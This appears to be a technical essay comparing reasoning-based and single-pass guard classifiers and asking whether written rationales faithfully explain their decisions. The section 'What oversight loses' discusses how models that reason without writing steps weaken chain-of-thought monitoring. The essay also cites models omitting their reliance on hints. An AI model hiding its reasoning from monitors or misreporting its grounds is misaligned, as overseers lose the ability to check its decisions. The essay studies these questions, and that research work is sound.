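More runs can't make up for a small test set. Suppose two students disagree on 60 of 1,000 test calls, and the one trained on rationales is right on 35 of those. It leads by 10 calls, or one percentage point. If the students were equally good, chance would often give one of them a lead of about √60, or 8 calls.

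Even a promising result is hard to interpret without a label-only baseline. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes CoLaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that trains on written rationales but doesn't write them in use. During training, six latent steps gradually replace the written reasoning. In each step, the network takes its own internal state as the next input instead of a word. CoLaGuard scored 83.78 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). GuardReasoner, which learned from the same collection of traces and writes out its reasoning, scored 83.77.

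CoLaGuard still scored 80.92 when run without its latent steps, while Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard of the same size, scored 75.55. Sai and colleagues take this as a sign that training on reasoning provides a strong baseline by itself. But Llama Guard 3 learned from different data, and the researchers didn't train a copy of CoLaGuard on labels alone, so the training examples could account for the whole difference. The test may also underestimate the method, because they trained CoLaGuard to use six latent steps and then ran it with none.

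### The same guard with and without reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares models trained with and without reasoning traces on GuardReasoner's data set of 127,465 conversations. Each conversation has a reasoning trace and labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the chatbot complied, and whether its response was harmful. Na trained two versions of each of two models, one to write the trace and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimiser and schedule. Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier that can't write text, on the labels. The scores are average F1 over the three tasks, from three runs of each version.

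| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then labels | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | Not possible | 82.90 |

The Llama result is the most informative. With three runs of each version and standard deviations of at most 0.4 points, the difference is uncertain by up to about 0.9 points either way. That rules out a large benefit from reasoning on these tests, but not a gain of half a point. The published GuardReasoner model of the same size, which had a more elaborate training procedure, scored 82.05.

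Reasoning lowered T5's score by about 7 points. A model this small makes mistakes in a long trace, and those mistakes become part of the input for its verdict. Na suspects a problem of this kind and treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

LeanGuard had the highest score, but its base model is newer and reads text in both directions, so the comparison with Llama doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. LeanGuard's score does show that a small single-pass classifier can be good enough for these tests. With a quarter of the training data, it still scored 81.43.

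Na also changed some of the training labels at random to test how well LeanGuard tolerates label errors. Its score fell from 83.04 in one run with clean labels to 82.16 with 10% of the labels corrupted, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%. It lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, compared with about 1.6 for a label-only T5, which shows that LeanGuard tolerates label errors well. Na concludes that a heavier reasoning guard may not be the more robust choice, but didn't train one on corrupted labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning guards tolerate errors worse.

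None of these experiments tests using reasoning only during training. Every student trained on traces also had to write them before its verdict, and Na found signs that the verdict was usually settled before the trace began. A student that learns to predict the trace as an extra target could do better than both Llama versions. Wadhwa and colleagues saw such a gain on everyday-knowledge questions when they put the rationale after the label. The existing data already contains the traces needed to train such a student.

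### Where a reasoning guard kept its lead

A follow-up paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), compared a single-pass guard for text and images with a reasoning guard. The single-pass guard, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 123,093 examples without their reasoning traces. The reasoning guard has 3 billion parameters and was trained on the same collection with the traces.

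| What the guard checks | ResponseGuard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses, all | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| User requests, all | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| User requests, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 |

On responses, ResponseGuard scored slightly higher and took 67.6 ms per verdict, compared with 10.12 seconds for the reasoning guard. Checking a response adds to the user's wait, so the reasoning guard's extra time clearly wasn't justified there. On requests, the reasoning guard led by almost 3 points, mostly because of images. Na attributes this to poor perception of images, since both guards use an image encoder that their training leaves unchanged, but a shared limitation doesn't explain why one guard did better. The guards also differ in base model, size and training objective, so the reasoning may or may not have caused the lead.

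ResponseGuard is fast enough to recheck a response after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished, typically after 7% of the text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless responses, which is too many for most chatbots. The guard also reads the user's request, which may partly explain the early stops, so they don't prove that it can spot harm early in the response itself.

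### Why average accuracy can mislead

Harmful messages are rare in most real traffic, so a guard has to keep its false-positive rate low. Engineers can raise the threshold for a warning until only 1% of harmless messages exceed it, then measure recall at that threshold. In Na's first study, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

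Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, both guards raise 10,000 false alarms. LeanGuard catches 448 harmful messages and the reasoning guard catches 101, but their accuracy is almost identical, at 98.95% and 98.91%. A guard that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy than either, at 99.90%.

LeanGuard and the reasoning guard have different architectures, which could explain part of the gap. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on GuardReasoner's data, then had the same model classify texts with and without writing a trace first. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but lowered its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

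Applied to the same million messages, these rates give the following results.

| Guard | False-positive rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 1% | 448 | 10,000 | 22 |
| Na's reasoning guard | 1% | 101 | 10,000 | 99 |
| Llama without reasoning | 1% | 400 | 10,000 | 25 |
| Llama with reasoning | 1% | 138 | 10,000 | 72 |
| Llama without reasoning | 0.1% | 198 | 1,000 | 5 |
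| Llama with reasoning | 0.1% | 37 | 1,000 | 27 |

At its default threshold, Llama with reasoning would catch 769 harmful messages but raise 153,000 false alarms. The 80.6% accuracy comes from that setting.

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss of recall to overconfidence. In one example, a model initially gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. Such errors score as high as correct detections, so any threshold strict enough to remove them also removes many correct detections. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes tended to get middling scores, which a strict threshold filters out.

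Reasoning can still help at strict thresholds when it prevents nearly all false positives. On questions about Covid-19, a larger model had to flag answers that the source documents didn't support. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2%, but the model still has to write out its reasoning for every decision.

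Llama's direct mode is also a rough test of this approach, since the model trained on reasoning traces and then answered without them. Compared with the original Llama answering directly, its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.9%, while its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 31.8% to 40.0%. Chegini and colleagues didn't fine-tune a copy on labels alone, so the better recall may not come from the traces.

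Measuring recall at such low false-positive rates takes a lot of harmless test data. One test set in this study has only 446 responses, so a 1% limit allows at most four false positives, and a single odd response can move the threshold a long way. To estimate a false-positive rate to within about 10% of its value, engineers need roughly 100 false positives. That means 10,000 harmless examples for a rate of 1%, and 100,000 for 0.1%. For a scam warner, each example should be a separate genuine call, because prefixes of the same call tend to share errors.

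### Whether the tests are too easy

Defenders of reasoning guards can reply that the usual moderation tests don't need reasoning, because many harmful texts are obviously harmful and a model only has to recognise them. Na accepts this as a possible explanation and expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or take several steps to apply.

Results from harder tests partly support the reply. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained guard models that read a list of policies along with each message and can answer with or without reasoning. The researchers rated a policy as hard for a message when three other models tended to disagree about the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on easy cases, but on hard ones it added 7 to 9 points to one model's F1 score and raised another's from 21.8 to 44.9.

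Hard cases made up only about 15% of the training data, so an average can easily hide the results on them. Across all of AdaGuard's tests, reasoning raised the first model's score by only 0.4 points. Late in training, when this model chose to reason about a policy, it corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and made a correct one wrong about 17% of the time. Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated the test policies with the same process as the training data, so real policies may give different results.

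But a difficult test doesn't necessarily reward reasoning. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 543 conversations in which a chatbot has to follow company policies. The policies have a median of 10 rules and as many as 91. One sample rule is to connect the user to customer service only after the user has said "representative" four times. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's results on this test and on WildGuard, a conventional safety test whose topics weren't in the training data.

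| Training | Company policies (F1) | WildGuard (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Labels alone | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| Labels and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.4 | 68.0 |

Training on labels alone was enough for new rules of a familiar kind, even complicated ones. The reasoning version did better when the subject changed. But only that version also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. That stage could account for some or all of the 15-point gain on WildGuard.

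Hoover and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter guard, with reasoning traces for a third of its supervised examples. Over seven tests it averaged 79.7 when it wrote its reasoning and 78.4 when it didn't. The small drop is encouraging for using reasoning only during training, but this experiment has no baseline trained only on labels either.

A model can also score well on a policy test by recognising suspicious conversations without applying the rules. *LPG* (2026) describes a check for this that deletes only the rule a conversation breaks, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter guard, which its developers trained specifically to apply policies, did so in only 36%.

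For a harder test of the scam warner, engineers could leave one type of scam out of training, such as callers who pretend to be the police, and then compare all the versions of the student on it. They could also reuse the edited calls that test the teacher, in which the caller invites the customer to contact her branch. A student that has learned the reason should rate these calls as much less suspicious than the originals. These tests could show a benefit from rationales that a random sample of familiar calls might miss.

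### Measuring the whole delay

A student's speed matters only as part of the delay that users experience. For the scam warner, engineers should measure the delay from the end of the caller's decisive sentence to the warning's appearance on the screen. Suppose transcription takes 0.5 seconds, the student checks the transcript every 2 seconds, and each check takes 20 ms. The average wait for the next check is 1 second, so the warning appears after about 1.5 seconds. If the phone requires two positive checks in a row to avoid false alarms, the delay rises to 3.5 seconds. Checking every second would then save 1.5 seconds, while doubling the student's speed would save only 10 ms. Engineers should also report the slowest 1% of warnings under a realistic load, because an average can obscure long delays for calls that had to queue.

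A guard can be slow even without reasoning. AdaGuard took 2.64 seconds per example with reasoning turned off, because it still wrote about 116 tokens of structured verdicts. CoLaGuard with no latent steps took 236 ms, about twice as long as Llama Guard 3, possibly because its answers were longer. An image added 88 ms to the 67.6 ms ResponseGuard took for a text verdict. LeanGuard's roughly 100-fold advantage is an estimate of computing work, not a measured difference in waiting time.

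### When the policy changes

Rationales also make a system more expensive to update. Na argues that a reasoning guard needs a completely new set of traces whenever the policy changes, but didn't measure the cost. Generating the text is probably cheap. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model generates about 289 tokens per example, so new traces of that length for all 127,465 conversations would total about 37 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, they would cost $370, plus the cost of having the teacher read the conversations. The scam warner would need about 1.8 million tokens for 60-token rationales at six prefixes of each of 5,000 calls.

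Checking the new text takes more effort. At a minute each, people would need 10 hours to check 600 rationales, a 2% sample of the scam warner's 30,000. Then the engineers have to filter the rationales, retrain the student and repeat the comparison with the label-only baseline, preferably over several runs.

A rationale can also become outdated while its label is still correct. Suppose the bank starts asking customers to stay on the line while it freezes a card. The recorded scam calls are still scams, so engineers could still train a label-only student on their labels. But any rationale that treats "stay on the line" as something a real bank would never say is now wrong, and training on it would teach the student to treat the bank's own calls as suspicious. Engineers can reduce the work of updating rationales by recording which rules and facts each one relies on, then regenerating only those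 affected by a change.

DynaGuard and AdaGuard read the policy each time they run, so updating it only requires editing a document, not retraining. But the guard has more text to process for every decision, and the deleted-rule test shows that it may not follow the edit.

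## What can be explained when the model is running

A customer who gets a scam warning during a call may want to know the reason before she hangs up, since the caller could be from her bank. Her phone could show a rationale the teacher wrote months earlier for a similar recorded call, or one the student writes for this call after making its decision. If the student writes a reasoning trace before every decision, the phone could show that trace. The table assumes 60 tokens of text at 20 ms each.

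| What the customer sees | Could the text have influenced this warning? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's rationale for a similar call | Only by shaping the student's weights during training | None for the warning, and a quick search for the explanation |
| A rationale the student writes after deciding | No | None for the warning, 1.2 seconds for the explanation |
| A trace the student writes before deciding | Yes | 1.2 seconds for every decision, including "no warning" |

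Showing a rationale from another call takes little compute, but it may mention things that this caller never said, so the phone would have to present it as an example of a similar scam. Engineers could choose the example by finding the recorded call whose internal representation in the student is closest to that of the live call. The match would not show why the student represents the two calls similarly. It might be because both callers named the same bank, while the rationale is about branch staff.

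Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured how much writing text first delays a spoken reply in a live conversation. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model takes in two seconds of speech at a time and then produces speech. Without any text, the wait before it started to speak was 0.29 times the length of the input. Drafting the reply in words first raised this to 0.56, and also transcribing the user's speech raised it to 0.85. The model could still keep up, but it ran on a data-centre processor, and each piece of text was at most 25 words long. Drafting also nearly doubled one measure of how closely the replies matched those of real people, from 10.3 to 19.8. But the model wrote only drafts and transcripts, not reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written justification would have helped.

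### Reasons that come after the decision

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how they worked together. The dual-head objective doesn't require this, because both of its losses could reach zero even if the decision and the text relied on different parts of the call.

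Suppose that in every recorded scam where the caller warns the customer about branch staff, he also mentions a "safe account". The classification head might learn to detect only "safe account", while the reasoning head learns to produce text about branch staff because the teacher's rationales always include it. On familiar scams, the student would classify the call correctly and give an excellent rationale. If a caller then told a customer to avoid her branch and buy gift cards, without mentioning a safe account, the student would give no warning. The engineers could not have predicted this failure from its earlier rationales.

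The two heads share most of the network, so the reasons in the rationale may well overlap with the evidence behind the decision. The rationale is therefore a plausible guess at the basis for the decision, but someone still has to check it.

If the student wrongly flags a genuine call, a reasoning head that hasn't seen the decision may contradict it by explaining why the call is legitimate. Engineers can prevent this by giving the explanation writer the student's decision, but then it may justify any decision it receives. They can test for this by giving it the opposite decision for a few hundred calls. If its explanations are as confident for the wrong decisions as for the right ones, they won't help the customer spot a mistake.

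In SCOTT, Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning can shape an answer only if it comes first. If a student answers before explaining, or learns to write rationales as a side task, writing the rationale "does not affect the decision making by design". They conclude that such rationales are not guaranteed to be faithful, so they trained only students that reason before answering.

The premise is correct, but an explanation can describe a decision accurately without causing it, just as a flight recorder can record a flight without affecting it. If a student's explanation writer could read which features had contributed to the score, its report would be faithful even though it came later. Engineers therefore have a reason to demand separate evidence for an explanation that follows the decision, but they can't conclude from this argument that the explanation is false.

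### Fast explanations in S-MARC

S-MARC, the system by Zhou and colleagues that labels each second of a conversation, writes an explanation after every decision. Its training data, ConversationGoT-120h, contains 60 hours of real conversations and 60 hours of synthetic ones. For each second, GPT-4o selected relevant earlier sentences, and GPT-5 used them to choose two labels, one for the purpose of the speech and one for the turn-taking. GPT-5's reasoning became the rationale for that second. Neither model had access to later parts of the conversation.

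In use, S-MARC predicts both labels in about 0.10 seconds. After the labels are fixed, it selects relevant sentences from the previous 90 seconds and writes an explanation, which takes another 0.74 seconds on average. The whole process takes 0.82 seconds per second of audio on average, but 5% of explanations take longer than 1.05 seconds, so they can fall slightly behind the conversation.

The rationales might still have shaped the label predictor during training, as they do in a dual-head student. The paper's appendix indicates that they didn't. The predictor's training loss is

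L = 1.3 × L_purpose + 1.3 × L_turn,

where the two terms measure errors in the two kinds of label. Separate losses train the component that selects sentences and the one that writes the rationale. The writer also receives its input as ordinary text, which would normally stop its errors from adjusting the predictor's weights. Removing the explanation component would therefore leave S-MARC's labels unchanged. The teacher's reasoning may have helped indirectly, since GPT-5 reasoned before choosing the labels that the predictor learned from, but a label-only student would get the same benefit.

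Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rationales and compared them with those of two large models that received the same context.

| Writer | Time | Alignment | Justification | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MARC | 0.74 s | 4.31 | 4.42 | 4.03 | 4.50 |
| S-MARC with randomly chosen sentences | 0.73 s | 3.38 | 3.04 | 3.29 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 s | 3.52 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
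| GPT-5 | 16.98 s | 4.60 | 4.18 | 4.43 | 4.78 |

S-MARC came close to GPT-5's ratings in less than a twentieth of the time, which is impressive if the aim is to produce readable explanations during a conversation. But the ratings measure whether a rationale is plausible and well supported by the conversation, not how the predictor chose its labels. For example, in the second row, replacing the selected sentences with random ones made the explanations much worse but couldn't have changed the labels, because S-MARC selects the sentences after predicting the labels.

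People can also be too ready to accept a plausible output. When volunteers saw S-MARC's label for the purpose of each second, they agreed with it 97% of the time. But its F1 scores against the dataset's own labels ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across the four purposes. Either many of the dataset's labels are questionable, or the volunteers approved labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

One could test whether a rationale is faithful by removing the sentence it cites and running the predictor again to see whether its label changes. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test. In the training data, the cited sentences came from about a minute earlier on average. The predictor has a recurrent memory, so a sentence that old could affect its label, but whether someone is carrying on or interrupting probably depends mostly on the last second or two.

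### Reasons that come before the decision

A rationale written before the answer can influence it, but the student may ignore the rationale. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing half the tokens in their students' rationales before the students answered. For a student trained on human-written rationales, accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions fell by only 1.1%. Larger students answered more questions correctly but were less faithful to their rationales, apparently because they could answer without them. Their training method, SCOTT, made students more sensitive to such changes, so the problem can be at least partly fixed.

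Na looked for the same problem in a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. When the guard generated several new traces for each text, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the trace justifies a decision the guard has already made. That may be right, but sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict most of the time, even if each verdict depended on its trace.

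Na also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state. Na trained it to recognise a harmful verdict from the guard's state just before the guard gave the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's average confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. This suggests that the trace added little, but it doesn't prove that the verdict was fixed before the trace, because the earliest reading came after the guard had begun writing. The average could also have stayed flat because the probability rose for some texts and fell for others, and Chegini and colleagues did find that a guard could grow overconfident while it reasoned.

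Na argues on theoretical grounds that a trace adds no information about the verdict, because the guard generates the trace from the input alone. Na acknowledges that the trace could still make the verdict easier to compute. The intermediate lines of a long multiplication contain no new information either, but many models can't get the answer without them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closer to showing an answer that precedes the reasoning. On some reasoning tasks, a simple probe could read the model's final answer from its internal state before the trace began. The trace may still have had an effect, since a model may start with a guess and then check it. Researchers have to change the written steps to find out whether they matter.

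Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on a large scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one of its reasoning steps, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. They collected more than 21,000 continuations from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

| Task | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
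|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general-knowledge exam) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model usually recovered on easy tasks, by correcting the error or ignoring it. On harder tasks it was much more likely to follow the error. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they also ran matched tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type. False statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of the maths continuations, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of continuations on a harder arithmetic task. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of error. The model may have got some answers wrong because it was already unsure, although the failed continuations repeated more of the planted text than the successful ones.

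Engineers choose a single-pass student when the teacher is almost as accurate without written steps. Those are the tasks where the answer is least likely to depend on a written trace, so engineers may give up less explanation than it seems. The exceptions are the rare, complicated cases where reasoning changes the verdict and a trace would be most informative.

Even when an answer depends on the trace, the trace can omit other things that affected the answer. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Similarly, a scam warner could write about branch staff and use that reason, while the caller's accent also raised its score without being mentioned. Asking for a more relevant-sounding trace doesn't solve this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well traces matched the concepts active inside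 a small model, and how much the traces affected its answers. On school science questions, 52% of the traces with an above-median match had an above-median effect on the answer, compared with 48% of the others. In one example, the evidence in the trace supports option B, but the model answers D.

### What oversight loses

Losing written reasoning is a wider concern for AI agents, which can take actions as well as give answers. Developers commonly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. In AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude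 that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. If a student model never writes out its reasoning, a monitor can examine only its inputs, outputs and internal activity. That is less worrying in a scam warner, which can only produce a score, than in an agent that can run commands, but it still removes one way of noticing faulty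 reasoning before it leads to a bad decision.

### Substitutes for written reasoning

The right substitute depends on who wants the explanation. The customer mainly needs to know what is suspicious about the call. "A real bank wouldn't ask you to hide this from your branch" is true and useful, even if the student's score depended on something else. Engineers fixing a false alarm, and anyone checking whether the student is biased against certain callers, need to know what the score actually depended on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies it as a static sign. If the car's trace reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may repair the wrong part of the system.

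| Substitute | What it explains | Delay before the warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation on request | What is suspicious about the call | None | It may not match the student's own grounds |
| Slower reasoning model for some calls | The slower model's own verdict | None, if the warning doesn't wait for it | It sees only the calls that someone selects |
| Changing the input and scoring it again | What the student's score depends on | None, if it runs afterwards | It finds influential words but gives no reasons |

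For guard models, Na suggests running a fast classifier on everything and generating a rationale only when someone asks for an audit trail. The student can write the rationale if the engineers keep its reasoning head, or a larger model can write it from the transcript and the decision. The larger model will usually write more clearly, but it has no access to the student's internal state. The phone should therefore present the text as information about the call, without claiming that it was the reason for the warning.

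A slower model can do more because its verdict can affect what happens next. Suppose a service follows 100,000 calls a day, the student flags 1,000 of them, and a reasoning model takes 10 seconds to review a call. Reviewing the flagged calls takes under 3 hours of computing a day, while reviewing every call once would take about 278 hours. The student can warn the customer immediately, and the bank can use the slower model's verdict to decide whether to delay a transfer. If the two models disagree, engineers may find a weakness in the student by reading the slower model's trace, though the trace describes the slower model's decision rather than the student's.

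Reviewing only flagged calls would never reveal a scam that the student missed. The engineers could add a random sample, but misses are rare. If 50 of the 99,000 unflagged calls are scams, a daily random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one scam every two days. Reviewing the calls that scored just below the threshold would probably find more. It would still overlook scams that the student scored very low, so the engineers need some random checks too.

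Changing the input is the most direct way to learn about the student itself. Suppose it scores the first four sentences of the earlier scam call at 0.95. The engineers remove one sentence at a time and score the remaining three, which takes four extra passes, or 80 ms. If removing the sentence about branch staff lowers the score to 0.30, and removing any other sentence leaves it above 0.90, the sentence about branch staff was decisive. The phone could highlight that sentence almost as soon as the warning appears.

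This works less well when a call contains several strong clues. If the caller has also offered a "safe account", removing the sentence about branch staff might barely change the score, because either clue is enough on its own. Removing sentences in pairs can reveal this, and a six-sentence call has only 15 pairs, but the number grows quickly with the length of the call. Deleting a sentence can also make the conversation sound unnatural, and the gap itself may affect the student's score. Replacing the sentence with a harmless one of similar length is often better, as in the edited calls that test the teacher.

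The same method can check an explanation before anyone sees it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in a trace and see whether the model behaves as the trace implies. In the scam warner, the student would write its rationale after the warning. A language model would then edit the sentence in the call that the rationale relies on, and the student would score the edited call. If the score barely moved, the phone would withhold the rationale and show only general advice. The customer would wait a few seconds for the explanation, but the warning would not be delayed.

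Passing this test doesn't show that the rationale is complete. Engineers have to think of any influence the rationale omits, such as a caller's accent, and test for it separately. If the student takes audio, they could have speakers with different accents read the same few hundred genuine calls and compare the scores. If it takes transcripts, they could add grammatical mistakes that a non-native speaker might make.

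Engineers can also make part of the explanation faithful by design. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method in which a model translates a question into a computer program and the program produces the answer, so the answer has to follow from the written steps. The method doesn't suit open-ended reasoning, but a similar design could suit the scam warner. In a single pass, the student would answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the call, like those suggested earlier as first training targets. A simple rule would then turn the answers into a decision, and the phone could show her the answers the rule used to trigger the warning. This wouldn't explain why the student answered "yes" to a question, and the student would miss any scam whose signs weren't on the list.
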